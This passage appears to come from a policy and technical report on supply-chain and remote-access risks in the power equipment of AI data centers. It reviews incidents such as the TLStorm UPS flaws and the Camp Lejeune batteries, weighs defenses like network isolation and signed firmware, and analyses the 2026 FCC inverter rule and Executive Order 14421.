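| Sensor chip or gate driver | Control of the chip's design or factory | Cause wrong readings or early failures |
| Digital power controller | Access to the management bus inside the server or power shelf | Change voltages and protection limits |
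| BMS, UPS network card or cooling controller with remote access | A login, a software flaw or control of updates | Disconnect batteries, switch off outputs or stop pumps |
| Manufacturer's remote service platform | Access to the manufacturer's systems | Send the same command to many sites |

A single transistor has no memory and no network link. A hostile factory could give it weak insulation so that it failed after two years instead of ten, but could not choose the day it failed and would rarely know the customer. If such transistors raised the yearly failure rate of server power supplies from 1% to 10%, a 100 MW site with 18,200 of them would replace about 35 a week instead of three or four. That would be expensive and could use up the spares, but staff would notice the failures increasing and the site would keep running.

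A digital power controller is more dangerous because its settings are in rewritable memory. A voltage regulator's controller connects to a management bus, a pair of wires that the server uses to read temperatures and adjust voltages. Anyone who takes over the server's management processor may be able to reach that bus. In 2023, Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham showed on a server board from Supermicro, an American company, that an attacker with this access could raise the voltage enough to destroy the server's main processor. The attack did not depend on where the power chips came from.

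An attacker with a valid remote login to a BMS, UPS card or cooling controller can do harm without changing its hardware or firmware. The attacker only has to use a normal function at the wrong time, such as opening a battery's contactors, switching off an output or stopping a pump. If one command stops every pump in a cooling loop, the processors must slow down or shut off within seconds.

An attacker can also use the same connections to spy or to reach other equipment. In *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* (Behr and Vasquez, 2020), Andrew Ginter of Waterfall Security Solutions says that a compromised transformer monitor could give false reports and serve as a route to other computers in a substation. A data center runs a similar risk if it connects its UPS cards to the same network as its servers.

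How far the damage spreads depends on how many devices an attacker can reach. According to FCC (2026), a notice from the US communications regulator, the US Department of War decided in August 2026 that inverters that cannot feed power into the grid pose only local risks, which owners can generally manage. Most data center UPS units would fall into this group. But the accidental load losses in Northern Virginia show that many devices that each protect one site can still disturb the grid if they all disconnect at once.

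### Chip origin or control of firmware

A foundry could in theory add a hidden circuit to a microcontroller. But it usually doesn't know where the chip will be used, since the same model may control a washing machine or a UPS. The circuit would also have to escape detection in the designer's tests, and a signal to activate it would have to get through other companies' firmware and networks.

The company that writes the firmware has none of these difficulties. It knows exactly what the device does, can send an altered update to a single customer, and can make the change after one inspection and remove it before the next. A UPS with a Chinese-made microcontroller and firmware from a trusted company is therefore a smaller tampering risk than one with only Western chips that a Chinese company can log in to remotely.

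Origin matters more for some chips than for others. A cellular modem has its own processor and firmware, and outside signals can reach it directly. Changes to the silicon itself are very hard to find, and no update can remove them.

Changing who has access to equipment is usually easier than changing its hardware. A UPS maker may need six months or more to replace a microcontroller, while an owner can often cancel a remote login in a day. The owner can often also hire another company to service the equipment, but that company may still depend on the manufacturer for firmware and diagnostic software.

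### Why spare units don't protect against shared firmware

Suppose a server has two power feeds, each with its own UPS, and each UPS has a 1% chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If both units run the same faulty firmware and the fault hits them together, that chance rises to nearly 1%, and the second unit adds almost no protection.

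Most real systems are somewhere in between. Engineers often describe them with the share of failures that come from a common cause, β (beta). If each unit fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

P(both) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both units fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

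Even if only one failure in ten has a common cause, losing both power feeds is about eleven times as likely as it would be if the units failed independently.

Adding spare power supplies does not protect against a firmware fault that stops every unit at once. In a rack that has 30 power supplies and needs 27, the servers lose power only if four or more fail. If each unit has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of that is about 0.02%. If a tenth of that 1% risk comes instead from faulty firmware that stops every unit, the chance is at least 0.1%, no matter how many spares the owner adds.

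These figures describe accidents, which rarely happen at the worst moment. An attacker could wait for a grid failure and disable the batteries then.

### Undocumented radios in inverters and batteries

In May 2025, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. One source said that experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The sources feared that someone could use the radios to bypass the firewalls that utilities install. They would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, according to the version of the article in The Watch, a US military journal.

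The security expert Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025). An undocumented radio is a security problem but does not prove bad intent. Manufacturers often use one circuit board for several models, so a board may carry a radio that its buyer did not order. The US Department of Energy told Reuters at the time that such functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them.

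The department later gave some energy companies a report, dated January 20, 2026, on its own inspections. Its laboratories had examined about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documents. The department judged both differences unintentional and harmless, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). It found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality" in the inverters it examined, Groom reported for Reuters.

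This is the best public evidence, but 30 is a small sample. If 10% of all inverters had a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If only 2% had one, the sample would include none about 55% of the time. The inspections therefore make it unlikely that malicious radios are common, but they cannot rule out a few altered models or an altered shipment meant for one customer. The conclusion also covers only wireless functions, not everything the firmware could do.

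The claim about batteries is unresolved. The department's published conclusions concern inverters, and no comparable US inspection of Chinese batteries appears to be public. Batteries matter more than inverters for AI data centers because most outdoor storage systems contain Chinese cells and some come with Chinese electronics.

Later official warnings describe risks rather than inspection findings. When the US government restricted foreign inverters in July 2026, it argued that their remote connections "could enable" foreign companies to switch them off or collect data. The public notice, FCC (2026), does not identify a compromised device. The Czech cybersecurity agency had earlier called Chinese inverters in small solar plants a potential threat, according to pv magazine. A 2025 Danish case involved undocumented components in other energy equipment, but the trade group Green Power Denmark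 said the case was unrelated to the US reports.

Some regulators see little danger. Nick Myers, who led an inquiry for Arizona's utility regulator, told The Washington Post (*Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say*) that companies in the state either did not use the inverters in question or used too few to cause much trouble. His finding concerns Arizona's utilities and may not apply to data centers, since one with a large battery may depend on a single manufacturer's inverters for its whole site.

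### A remote shutdown in 2024

In November 2024, someone in China remotely shut down commercial-scale inverters in the United States and other countries, according to three people cited by Bastille. Bastille sells equipment that detects hidden radios, so it has an interest in publicizing such cases. The shutdown appears to have resulted from a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and its American partner Sol-Ark rather than an attempt to damage the grid.

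If that account is right, it is stronger evidence of the danger of remote access than the reports of hidden radios are. The owners lost the use of working equipment because another company could still send it commands, and the motive was commercial. The same could happen to a data center whose supplier has a dispute with a distributor or claims that a bill is unpaid.

### The transformer that went to a national laboratory

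In September 2017, the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity, ordered a large transformer from the Chinese manufacturer Jiangsu Huapeng for a substation in Colorado. It cost nearly $3 million and weighed about 227 metric tons. Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer* reports that before the transformer reached Houston by ship in 2019, the agency told the manufacturer to cancel the onward transport and installation and declined the warranty. The transformer then went to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

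The government has never publicly explained the decision. SecurityInfoWatch's *The U.S. electric industry is not responding to cyber-vulnerable Chinese equipment* alleges that investigators had already found hardware backdoors in another Chinese transformer and that the results from Sandia are classified. In July 2020, Robert M. Lee, head of the security company Dragos, and colleagues at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, gave the backdoor claim a credibility score of zero. They said the person making it had offered no evidence and was not in a position to know.

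A year later, Latham Saddler, a former White House intelligence official, made a similar claim in an interview cited in Mabee (2021), a complaint to federal regulators about Chinese grid equipment. He said inspectors had found hardware that would let someone in China switch the transformer off. Saddler was better placed to know than the earlier source, which makes the allegation harder to dismiss, but no one has published an inspection report, a photograph or a description of the part.

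The timing suggests that officials acted on suspicion. The agency canceled the manufacturer's installation work before the transformer arrived. About a month after sending the transformer to Sandia, the agency signed a $6.1 million contract that included a replacement. It had probably already decided, before any inspection was complete, not to install the original.

Behr and Vasquez report that most of the transformer's digital controls came from American companies. Jim Cai, the manufacturer's representative, said that the electronic accessories were American and British, and he denied that the company's equipment had ever caused a cybersecurity incident. The Wall Street Journal reported that suspicion had fallen on the insulating-oil monitor. If the monitor was the problem, an owner could have replaced it and kept the transformer.

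The question concerns more than one substation. Charles Durant, then a counterintelligence official at the Department of Energy, said the US energy sector had received more than 200 Chinese transformers in about ten years. Officials have not publicly reported malicious hardware in any of the others.

### The batteries at Camp Lejeune

The utility Duke Energy installed an 11 MW battery system from China's CATL at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, in April 2023. It disconnected the system that December because of concerns about CATL's links to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Latitude Media's *Duke Energy disconnects CATL batteries in North Carolina* (2023). A few days earlier, Senator Marco Rubio and colleagues had asked the defense secretary to reverse the decision to install the batteries.

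Duke later decided to remove the system permanently and replace it with one from an American or allied supplier. It also said that by 2027 it would stop specifying CATL products for its storage projects, according to Reuters' *Duke Energy to remove Chinese battery giant CATL from Marine Corps base*.

CATL called the accusations false and misleading. It said its products had passed safety and security reviews, including some by US authorities, Just Auto reported. It also said its US business and products did not collect, sell or share data, according to etn.news' *US utility disconnects CATL batteries citing security concerns, sparking row*.

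Neither the lawmakers nor Duke published evidence that the batteries had sent data to China or contained malicious code. CATL's statement about data addresses only part of the concern, because a battery that collects no data can still accept a command to disconnect. The public would have learned more from an independent test of who could log in to the system and change its firmware than from either side's statements. The case is better evidence of political risk than of tampering, since the owner lost a nearly new battery system without any public finding against the equipment.

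### The TLStorm flaws in a Western UPS

The clearest demonstration of physical damage through a UPS involves APC, a brand of France's Schneider Electric. On March 8, 2022, the security company Armis (2022) announced three flaws, which it named TLStorm, in APC's Smart-UPS products. Two were in the software that protects the unit's connection to the manufacturer's cloud service. The third was that the units did not properly check where new firmware came from.

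In a demonstration, Armis researchers used modified firmware to switch a unit's output on and off, change its voltage and waveform, and overheat the unit until it smoked. Schneider has sold about 20 million devices in the product line, and more than half of Armis's customers used them, according to SC Media. Armis sells products that monitor such devices, so it benefits from attention to their flaws, but Schneider confirmed the flaws and issued patches.

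The flaws appear to be programming mistakes, and Armis did not show that anyone had used them in an attack. Smart-UPS units are much smaller than the central UPS modules of an AI data center. They are common in offices, hospitals and network closets, so a large site might use some for its communications equipment. Armis demonstrated that firmware can make a UPS damage itself, but not that the larger models have the same weaknesses.

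In late March 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of Energy warned that intruders were getting into internet-connected uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), often because the owners had never changed the default passwords.

Chinese hackers can break into American infrastructure networks without Chinese equipment. In 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had entered the networks of American energy, water and communications organizations to prepare for possible sabotage. The group relied heavily on stolen logins and on flaws in routers and firewalls from Western brands, so a ban on Chinese power equipment would not have stopped it.

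### Network isolation

The most direct defense is to keep outside commands from reaching the equipment. An owner can put UPS cards, battery controllers and cooling units on a separate network with no route to the internet. A one-way gateway can still send readings to the control room while blocking incoming commands.

Isolation works only if the owner knows about every connection. A hidden cellular radio would bypass the firewall, though a radio scan can reveal one while it is transmitting. Turning off the radios is not enough, because a wired port can carry the same commands. A summary on Menéame, *No se encuentran pruebas definitivas de dispositivos ocultos en los inversores solares*, reports that the testing company Kiwa PI Berlin examined a Chinese inverter at a Spanish solar plant and found only wired connections. The owner could therefore protect that inverter by controlling access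 to its ports, but the test covered only one unit.

Contracts can also discourage owners from blocking remote access. The Department of Energy notes that manufacturers may keep this access for warranty or safety reasons. An owner who blocks it may lose the warranty or wait longer for repairs. Even if a network is isolated, a technician's laptop can carry malicious firmware into it.

Connected equipment also has security advantages. In the FDD discussion, Phoebe Benich, Stewart's co-author on *Electrotech Moneyball*, argues that modern devices can report suspicious activity and receive fixes quickly, while older equipment often cannot. A site that cuts every connection loses some of these advantages, but a gateway the owner controls can preserve much of the benefit without giving the manufacturer a permanent login.

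### Signed firmware

A digital signature lets a device check who issued a firmware update. The manufacturer calculates a short code from the firmware file and signs it with a secret key. The device verifies the signature with the matching public key and rejects the file if even one character has changed. Proper signature checks would have stopped the modified firmware in the TLStorm demonstration.

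Signatures on updates protect against outsiders but not against the manufacturer, which holds the secret key. Experts told Reuters that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, so an update with a valid signature from a Chinese supplier could still be malicious. A thief who steals the key can also sign malicious updates, whatever the manufacturer's nationality.

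An owner can reduce the damage from a bad update by installing it on one of two redundant feeds and waiting a few weeks before updating the other. This catches ordinary mistakes and makes the two feeds less likely to fail at the same time, but it does not catch code set to activate on a particular date.

Refusing all updates from a distrusted supplier is also unsafe, because known flaws then stay unpatched. US restrictions on foreign inverters would have blocked firmware updates for units already in use, so regulators waived that part of the rule until at least January 2029, according to Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026).

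### Component lists and inspection

A software bill of materials lists the programs and code libraries inside a device, and a hardware list does the same for chips and modules. Such lists help most when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used part. After TLStorm, Armis found five more flaws in network switches from Aruba and Avaya. Both manufacturers had misused a code library called NanoSSL, the same mistake that caused the flaws in the UPS units. An owner with good lists could have searched them for NanoSSL and found the devices to check.

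A component list contains only what the manufacturer declares, so it will not reveal a part that someone wanted to hide. A list can also be incomplete even when no one is hiding anything. The Department of Energy found that inverter documents often describe only the communication features that are switched on, and it advises owners to check the device itself and disable features they don't need.

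Inspectors can compare the list with the device by taking it apart, X-raying the circuit boards, scanning for radio signals and analyzing the firmware. But in the US study, about one in fifteen inverters differed from their documents for innocent reasons, so a mismatch should be investigated but is weak evidence of sabotage by itself.

Sampling also has limits. To be 95% sure of finding a change that affects 1% of units, inspectors have to examine about 300 at random. That is practical at a site with 18,200 power supply units, but a site with only 160 UPS modules has too few, so inspectors would have to check every one. All these methods can miss an altered circuit inside a chip, and a firmware update can make an earlier analysis out of date.

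### Mixed suppliers and hardwired limits

Buying from two manufacturers reduces the chance that one fault or one hostile company can shut down a whole site. Servers can keep running when one brand's equipment fails if each server has a feed from both brands and either feed can carry the full load. If half of the site's blocks use one brand of UPS and the rest use the other, a malicious update to one brand can still stop half of the site.

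Using two brands means maintaining two sets of spare parts, training and firmware. The brands may also share a chip, a contract manufacturer or a code library, as the NanoSSL flaws show. An attacker who wants only to get into the network, not to stop the whole site, has two products to search for flaws instead of one.

Simple protective devices can limit the damage when other defenses fail, as long as firmware cannot change their thresholds. Examples are the second protection chip in some batteries and a mechanical thermostat that keeps a backup pump running whatever the main controller does. These devices also have to fail safely, because one that disconnects healthy equipment causes an outage.

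## US restrictions and which parts of the chain they reach

The two main US restrictions of 2026 do not cover most of the power equipment inside an AI data center. A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule blocks new foreign-made inverters that can feed power into the grid. It covers the inverters of many site batteries, but few uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) and no ordinary server power supplies. Executive Order 14421 could cover substation transformers, breakers and site batteries with links to China, but it blocks nothing until the Energy Department finds particular equipment too risky. The department does not appear to have published any such finding by early December 2026.

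### How the FCC came to regulate inverters

Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, because their circuits can cause radio interference. Products on the FCC's Covered List, which national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, cannot get new authorizations. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that the FCC used to list particular companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 it has listed whole categories of foreign-made products, first drones and then home routers. It added inverters on July 28, 2026.

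The rule makes no exception for allies, so it applies to German and Korean inverters as well as Chinese ones. But Morrison Foerster says people in the industry widely understand these listings to be aimed at China.

The decision affects only new models. According to the FCC's fact sheet (FCC, 2026), companies can keep importing and selling models that are already authorized, and federal agencies can buy any model. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the FCC told a lawyer that existing authorizations do not expire. A Chinese inverter authorized in June 2026 could therefore stay on the market for years.

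But a manufacturer may find it hard to keep such a model in production. Stoel Rives points out that the FCC waived its limits on changes to listed products for software and firmware, but not for hardware. If a chip in an older inverter became scarce, the maker might not be allowed to sell a version with a different chip, so the rule could make a chip shortage worse.

Manufacturers can apply for an exemption until January 1, 2028. According to Stoel Rives, applicants must disclose their owners, their parts and the origin of their firmware, and present a plan to start or expand production in the United States. The application does not include a security test, so an exemption is better evidence that a company plans to manufacture in the United States than that its inverters are safe.

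### Why the first wording could cover a UPS

The FCC changed its definition of an inverter on August 20, after 23 days.

| | July 28 wording | August 20 wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the device does | Converts DC to AC or AC to DC | Converts DC to AC, works in parallel with the grid and sometimes delivers power to it |
| How it communicates | Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or "other similar connections" | The same, plus Ethernet and other wired links; a slot for a communication part is enough |
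| What counts as foreign | Anything except a US-made device whose US parts exceed 65% of the cost of all parts | The same, but devices eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign |

A double-conversion UPS fits the first description, because it converts power both ways and usually has a network card. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the July definition could have covered a much wider range of power equipment than the security concerns justified. If that definition had remained in force, Schneider, Vertiv and Eaton might have been unable to sell new UPS models in the United States unless they built them there with mostly American parts.

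The July wording arguably left out many of these units. It named only wireless connections, and Stoel Rives suggested that "similar" might mean other wireless ones. On that reading, it would not have covered a UPS whose card had only an Ethernet port.

It was also unclear whether the July definition covered server power supplies. They convert AC to DC and send readings to a rack manager, which matches most of the definition. But it also described the device as "bi-directional", according to Mondaq (2026), and an ordinary server power supply works in only one direction.

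### What the August wording leaves out

The new definition includes wired connections, so the argument about Ethernet no longer works. In early August, the FCC had told Martin that an inverter might fall outside the rule if its communication parts were in a separate box, but the new definition covers an inverter that has even an empty slot for those parts.

Most UPS units now fall outside the restrictions because their inverters do not normally work in parallel with the grid. An inverter works in parallel when it and the grid feed the same loads at the same time and surplus power can flow back to the utility, as with solar inverters. The inverter in a double-conversion UPS matches the grid's waveform but normally feeds the servers alone, and the usual rectifier in front of it lets power flow in but not out.

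Some UPS units, such as Eaton's, use their batteries to draw less from the grid when its frequency drops. This does not deliver power to the utility, so it should not bring them under the rule. The rule probably would cover a UPS with a two-way rectifier that could sell battery power to the grid. Davis Wright Tremaine considers ordinary UPS units less likely to be covered now, but advises owners to check models that connect to the utility and allow remote access.

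The FCC rule does not cover server power supplies. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) confirms that the rule excludes rectifiers, which only turn AC into DC. The 800-volt power racks that Nvidia's suppliers are developing are excluded for the same reason. Pump drives are also excluded because they produce AC only for their own motors.

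The main remaining data center device is the inverter of a site battery. It has to work in both directions to charge and discharge the battery, and it runs in parallel with the grid when it smooths the site's load. Buyers may find it hard to tell which models the rule covers. Euclid Power, a company that advises energy developers, notes that the Covered List names no inverter models and large battery inverters often have no FCC number to look up. Buyers have to ask the manufacturer for proof.

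The test for foreign content is also unclear for an inverter inside a battery container, because the rule does not specify whether to count the parts of the inverter or of the whole container. Suppose a US factory builds an inverter from $100,000 of parts, of which $70,000 are American, so it passes the 65% test. The factory then installs it in a container with $600,000 of Chinese cells and $300,000 of other American parts. Only 37% of the container's parts by value are American, so the container fails. The tax credit exemption could still help the inverter, but it depends on separate limits on foreign suppliers.

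The August change makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid, since an inverter that cannot feed power into the grid is mostly a risk to its owner. But that risk is the important one for a data center. The FCC rule does not stop a foreign company with remote access to a UPS from cutting power to the servers behind it.

### What Executive Order 14421 requires

President Trump signed the order on August 26, 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), numbers it Executive Order 14421, but several law firm publications, including one from Davis Wright Tremaine and National Law Review's *Grid Security Redux* (2026), call it 14420.

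Headlines described the order as a ban, but it blocks a purchase, import, transfer or installation only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The item is electrical equipment for the bulk-power system, meaning roughly the high-voltage grid and the power plants that keep it reliable.
2. The item is "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States".
3. A foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest in the deal, which can be as little as a contract to supply the equipment.
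4. The deal began after August 26, 2026.
5. The energy secretary has determined that a company tied to a covered country designed, made or supplied the equipment, or a critical component, software, maintenance service or remote access for it.
6. The secretary has also determined that the deal poses an undue risk, for example of sabotage or supply disruption, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

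The covered countries are those under US arms embargoes or similar sanctions. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) counts 24 of them and notes that China is the only one that supplies the power industry with a wide range of equipment. The secretary can add other countries.

A company meets the fifth condition if it is "subject to the jurisdiction" of a covered government, even if it is not Chinese-owned. A French or American company's factory in Shenzhen operates under Chinese law, so Western-brand equipment made there could count.

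The first condition is the hardest to apply to a data center. The order includes transmission lines of 69 kilovolts (kV) or more and excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy". It probably doesn't cover a small data center that receives 12.47 or 34.5 kV from its utility, but it may cover a large campus with its own 230 kV substation. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) predicts that the line between local distribution and large sites connected to the transmission grid will be a central issue in the rulemaking.

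Even on a large campus, the order may reach no further than the substation, because it describes the covered equipment as items used in substations, control rooms or power plants. Transformers, high-voltage breakers and protective relays in the campus substation fit that description fairly well, but the 480-volt transformers, busways and server racks inside the buildings do not.

It is less clear whether the order covers UPS units in data centers. The reading that fits the text better is that it covers only UPS units that support the grid's own facilities. The order's list is supposed to contain items used in substations, control rooms or power plants, and a UPS for servers is in none of these. The order also excludes items with broader uses unrelated to its security concerns. However, the list includes battery storage, backup generators and UPS systems "supporting critical infrastructure",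 and the US government counts information technology among its critical infrastructure sectors. The Energy Department could therefore still adopt a wider reading that includes a data center's UPS.

### Three cases

**An imported Chinese site battery.** Suppose a developer buys a battery with an included inverter from a Chinese company in November 2026, for a campus connected at 230 kV. The US order names battery storage, the battery is foreign-made, and the supplier is under Chinese jurisdiction. The main uncertainty is whether a battery on the customer's side of the substation is part of the bulk-power system.

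If it does, the developer can still buy the battery today, because the department has made no finding. But the deal began after August 26, so a finding made before the battery arrives could block its import or installation. The FCC rule would apply separately to the inverter, and only if it were a new model. If the Chinese company supplied a container without an inverter, that rule would not apply to the container.

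A factory in Texas puts Chinese cells into an American cabinet. The order exempts equipment assembled in the United States, so it appears not to cover the cabinet, no matter how much of the cabinet's value is Chinese. The cells are not on the equipment list, so the factory can probably keep importing them.

Mondaq's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) reads the order more broadly. Because the order mentions critical components, the article advises companies to check the origin of their parts wherever the final product is made. This is sound advice for a cabinet assembled in Mexico, which could fall under the order if it contains Chinese cells or a Chinese battery management system. It is less convincing for a cabinet assembled in Texas, because the reference to components applies only to deals for foreign-made equipment.

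Moving final assembly to the United States could therefore put the cabinet outside the order, even if it had the same parts and a Chinese company kept remote access to it. The department may try to prevent this through its definition of assembly. It also has a separate power to set conditions on older equipment that is "foreign manufactured or operated". The word "operated" might cover a US-assembled battery that a Chinese company controls remotely, but that power applies only to equipment that the owner acquired or installed by August 26.

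The order could apply to a UPS that an American company assembles in Mexico with a microcontroller from a Shanghai foundry, because the UPS is foreign-made. It would not apply if the company assembled the UPS in Ohio. For the UPS made in Mexico, the outcome depends on whether a data center UPS is grid equipment, whether the microcontroller is a "critical component", and whether the chip creates an undue risk.

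The order does not define "critical component." A finding of sabotage risk based on the chip alone would be weak, because the foundry does not control the firmware. A finding of supply risk would be easier to defend, because the microcontroller is essential to the UPS and slow to replace. But a restriction based on it would be hard to enforce, because many manufacturers cannot trace their chips to a factory.

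### What the Energy Department has done so far

The order gives the department 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish rules "as needed". It calls for the department to identify risky equipment "as soon as practicable" and makes a list of approved vendors optional. The first rules could therefore set up a procedure without banning any device. Mondaq's *DOE Seeks Public Comment On Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026), however, says the department must also designate the covered equipment and vendors by the December deadline.

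On September 9, the department asked for public comments on how to carry out the order, and it held a webinar a week later, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). The department's questions covered final assembly, foreign components, contract manufacturing and refurbished equipment, according to National Law Review. Comments closed on October 9. A November article by Cohen (2026), *Trump's Aug. 26 power-grid emergency order restricts imported bulk-power equipment*, described the department's findings as still to come, and no rule appears to have followed by early December.

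The rules also need to define when a deal begins. Suppose a developer signed a contract for a Chinese transformer in May 2026, before the order, and expects delivery in March 2027. The order's list of transactions includes purchase, import and installation, and existing contracts do not override its prohibitions. The developer could argue that the whole deal began in May, but the department could treat the import as a new transaction.

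Once it has made its findings, the department can also require owners to monitor, isolate, disconnect or replace equipment already in place. It first has to consider reliability, safety and whether secure replacements are available, and it can phase in the requirements. Large transformers take a long time to replace, so the department would have good reason to start with the control electronics or remote access.

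The order may affect purchases before the government issues any rules. Trump signed a similar order in May 2020, but the government never fully carried it out, and President Biden suspended it for 90 days in early 2021 and never reinstated it. Even so, Martin reports that some lenders and investors soon required developers to pay to replace any equipment the government might later reject, and that many financing agreements still contain such terms. Developers also bought somewhat fewer Chinese transformers and batteries for a time. A data center developer that depends on loans could face the same pressure now.

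### Origin or function

Many companies that commented on the order want rules based on what equipment can do. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that they support the aim of securing the grid but think geographic restrictions are misdirected and threaten investment. Energy storage companies said much the same in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback* (Bonner, 2026). Many of them asked the department to build on NERC's existing cybersecurity standards instead of creating new ones.

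These companies have an interest in keeping access to cheap or quickly available equipment, but their technical argument is sound. A Chinese battery cell cannot receive a command, while a Western UPS card with a software flaw can. The origin of software can also be hard to establish. *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that equipment makers said they needed clearer rules for digital products with this problem.

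NERC's existing standards would not solve the problem for data centers because they apply mainly to companies that own or operate parts of the grid, and most data centers are only customers.

One of the government's two arguments for considering a device's origin, made in the FCC notice of July 28, is that foreign companies could control devices remotely. Testing a device's functions cannot fully address this concern, because the company that controls the firmware can change it after the test. However, there is little public evidence that any company has done so to cause harm.

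The other argument concerns supply. Martin reports that the government found US-headquartered companies accounted for only 7% of US inverter shipments in 2020. According to the executive order, the growth of AI and data centers has made the country more dependent on reliable electricity. Even a perfectly secure inverter creates a supply risk if it is made only in a country that might stop exporting it. Origin is the right test for that risk, but the order applies it loosely because it accepts US-assembled products that cannot be built without Chinese parts.

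The August FCC rule already combines both approaches, because it covers only foreign inverters that can communicate and feed power to the grid. The Energy Department could similarly treat a battery cell, a battery management system and a remote service contract separately, and restrict only those that let someone in a covered country send commands.

### Procurement bans, tariffs and a possible import ban

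In Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, Congress also barred federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies, starting on December 23, 2027. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes many mature-node chips, and YMTC and CXMT make memory. The law does not name Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, which makes many power chips and microcontrollers.

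Starting October 1, 2027, Section 154 of the act for fiscal 2024 bars the Defense Department from buying batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL, BYD and EVE Energy. Neither law stops a private company from using these products in its own data center. But a manufacturer that sells the same UPS to government and private customers may prefer to remove the banned chips from every unit rather than make two versions.

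Tax rules affect private buyers more directly. pv magazine's *Burden of proof* (2026) explains that storage projects that begin construction after 2025 must meet limits on foreign suppliers to claim federal clean energy tax credits. Chinese cells count against a project even if an American factory assembles the battery, so these limits apply to the Texas cabinet that the executive order leaves out. A developer in a hurry can still buy the Chinese cells and give up the credit.

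Chinese chips also face tariffs, which the United States raised to 50% in January 2025. In December 2025, after an investigation of China's older-generation chips, it added another tariff that starts at zero and is due to rise in June 2027 to a rate it had not yet set. Both tariffs apply only to chips imported as separate goods, so they don't apply to a Chinese microcontroller inside a power supply made in Thailand. Even where the 50% tariff applies, it adds only $1 to the cost of a $2 microcontroller, which matters little in a UPS that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

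The import ban on Chinese data center equipment that officials were discussing in August 2026 would not affect the power chain. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reports that the ban concerned optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for fiber-optic cables. Officials were considering adding the transceivers to a national security list like the one that now includes inverters. Martin also mentions a possible ban on Chinese data center equipment, without naming a product, and probably means the same plan.

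### Two European approaches

Lithuania has a narrower rule than the United States. Since May 2025, it has banned companies from China and other countries it considers hostile from remotely accessing the controls of new solar, wind and storage facilities larger than 100 kilowatts. Existing facilities had until May 2026 to comply. Owners can still buy Chinese equipment, but they have to keep its maker from controlling it. Preventing tampering this way depends on finding every remote connection.

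The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to nearly all connected products, whatever their origin. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026. From December 2027, they will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates. These duties should reduce weaknesses like those researchers found in APC's UPS units, but they offer less protection against a manufacturer that deliberately sends a harmful update.

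### Measures compared with devices

The entries for the executive order describe what it could cover after the Energy Department makes its findings. "Federal chip ban" means the ban on government purchases that begins in December 2027.

| Device | FCC inverter rule | Executive Order 14421 | Other US measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, breakers and relays in a high-voltage substation | No | Likely, if foreign-made and linked to China | Federal chip ban for their electronics |
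| Transformers and switchgear inside the site | No | Probably not | Federal chip ban for their electronics |
| Imported Chinese site battery | Its inverter, if it is a new model | Likely on a large campus, but depends on where the grid ends | Tax credit limits; military battery ban |
| US-assembled battery with Chinese cells | Its inverter, if it is a new model and fails the US content and tax credit tests | Probably not | Tax credit limits; possibly the military battery ban |
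| UPS | Only if it can feed power into the grid | Unclear; not if assembled in the United States | Federal chip ban |
| Server power supply or 800-volt power rack | No | Probably not | Federal chip ban |
| Voltage regulator chips | No | Probably not | Tariffs if Chinese and imported separately; federal chip ban |
| Cooling equipment | No | Probably not | Federal chip ban |
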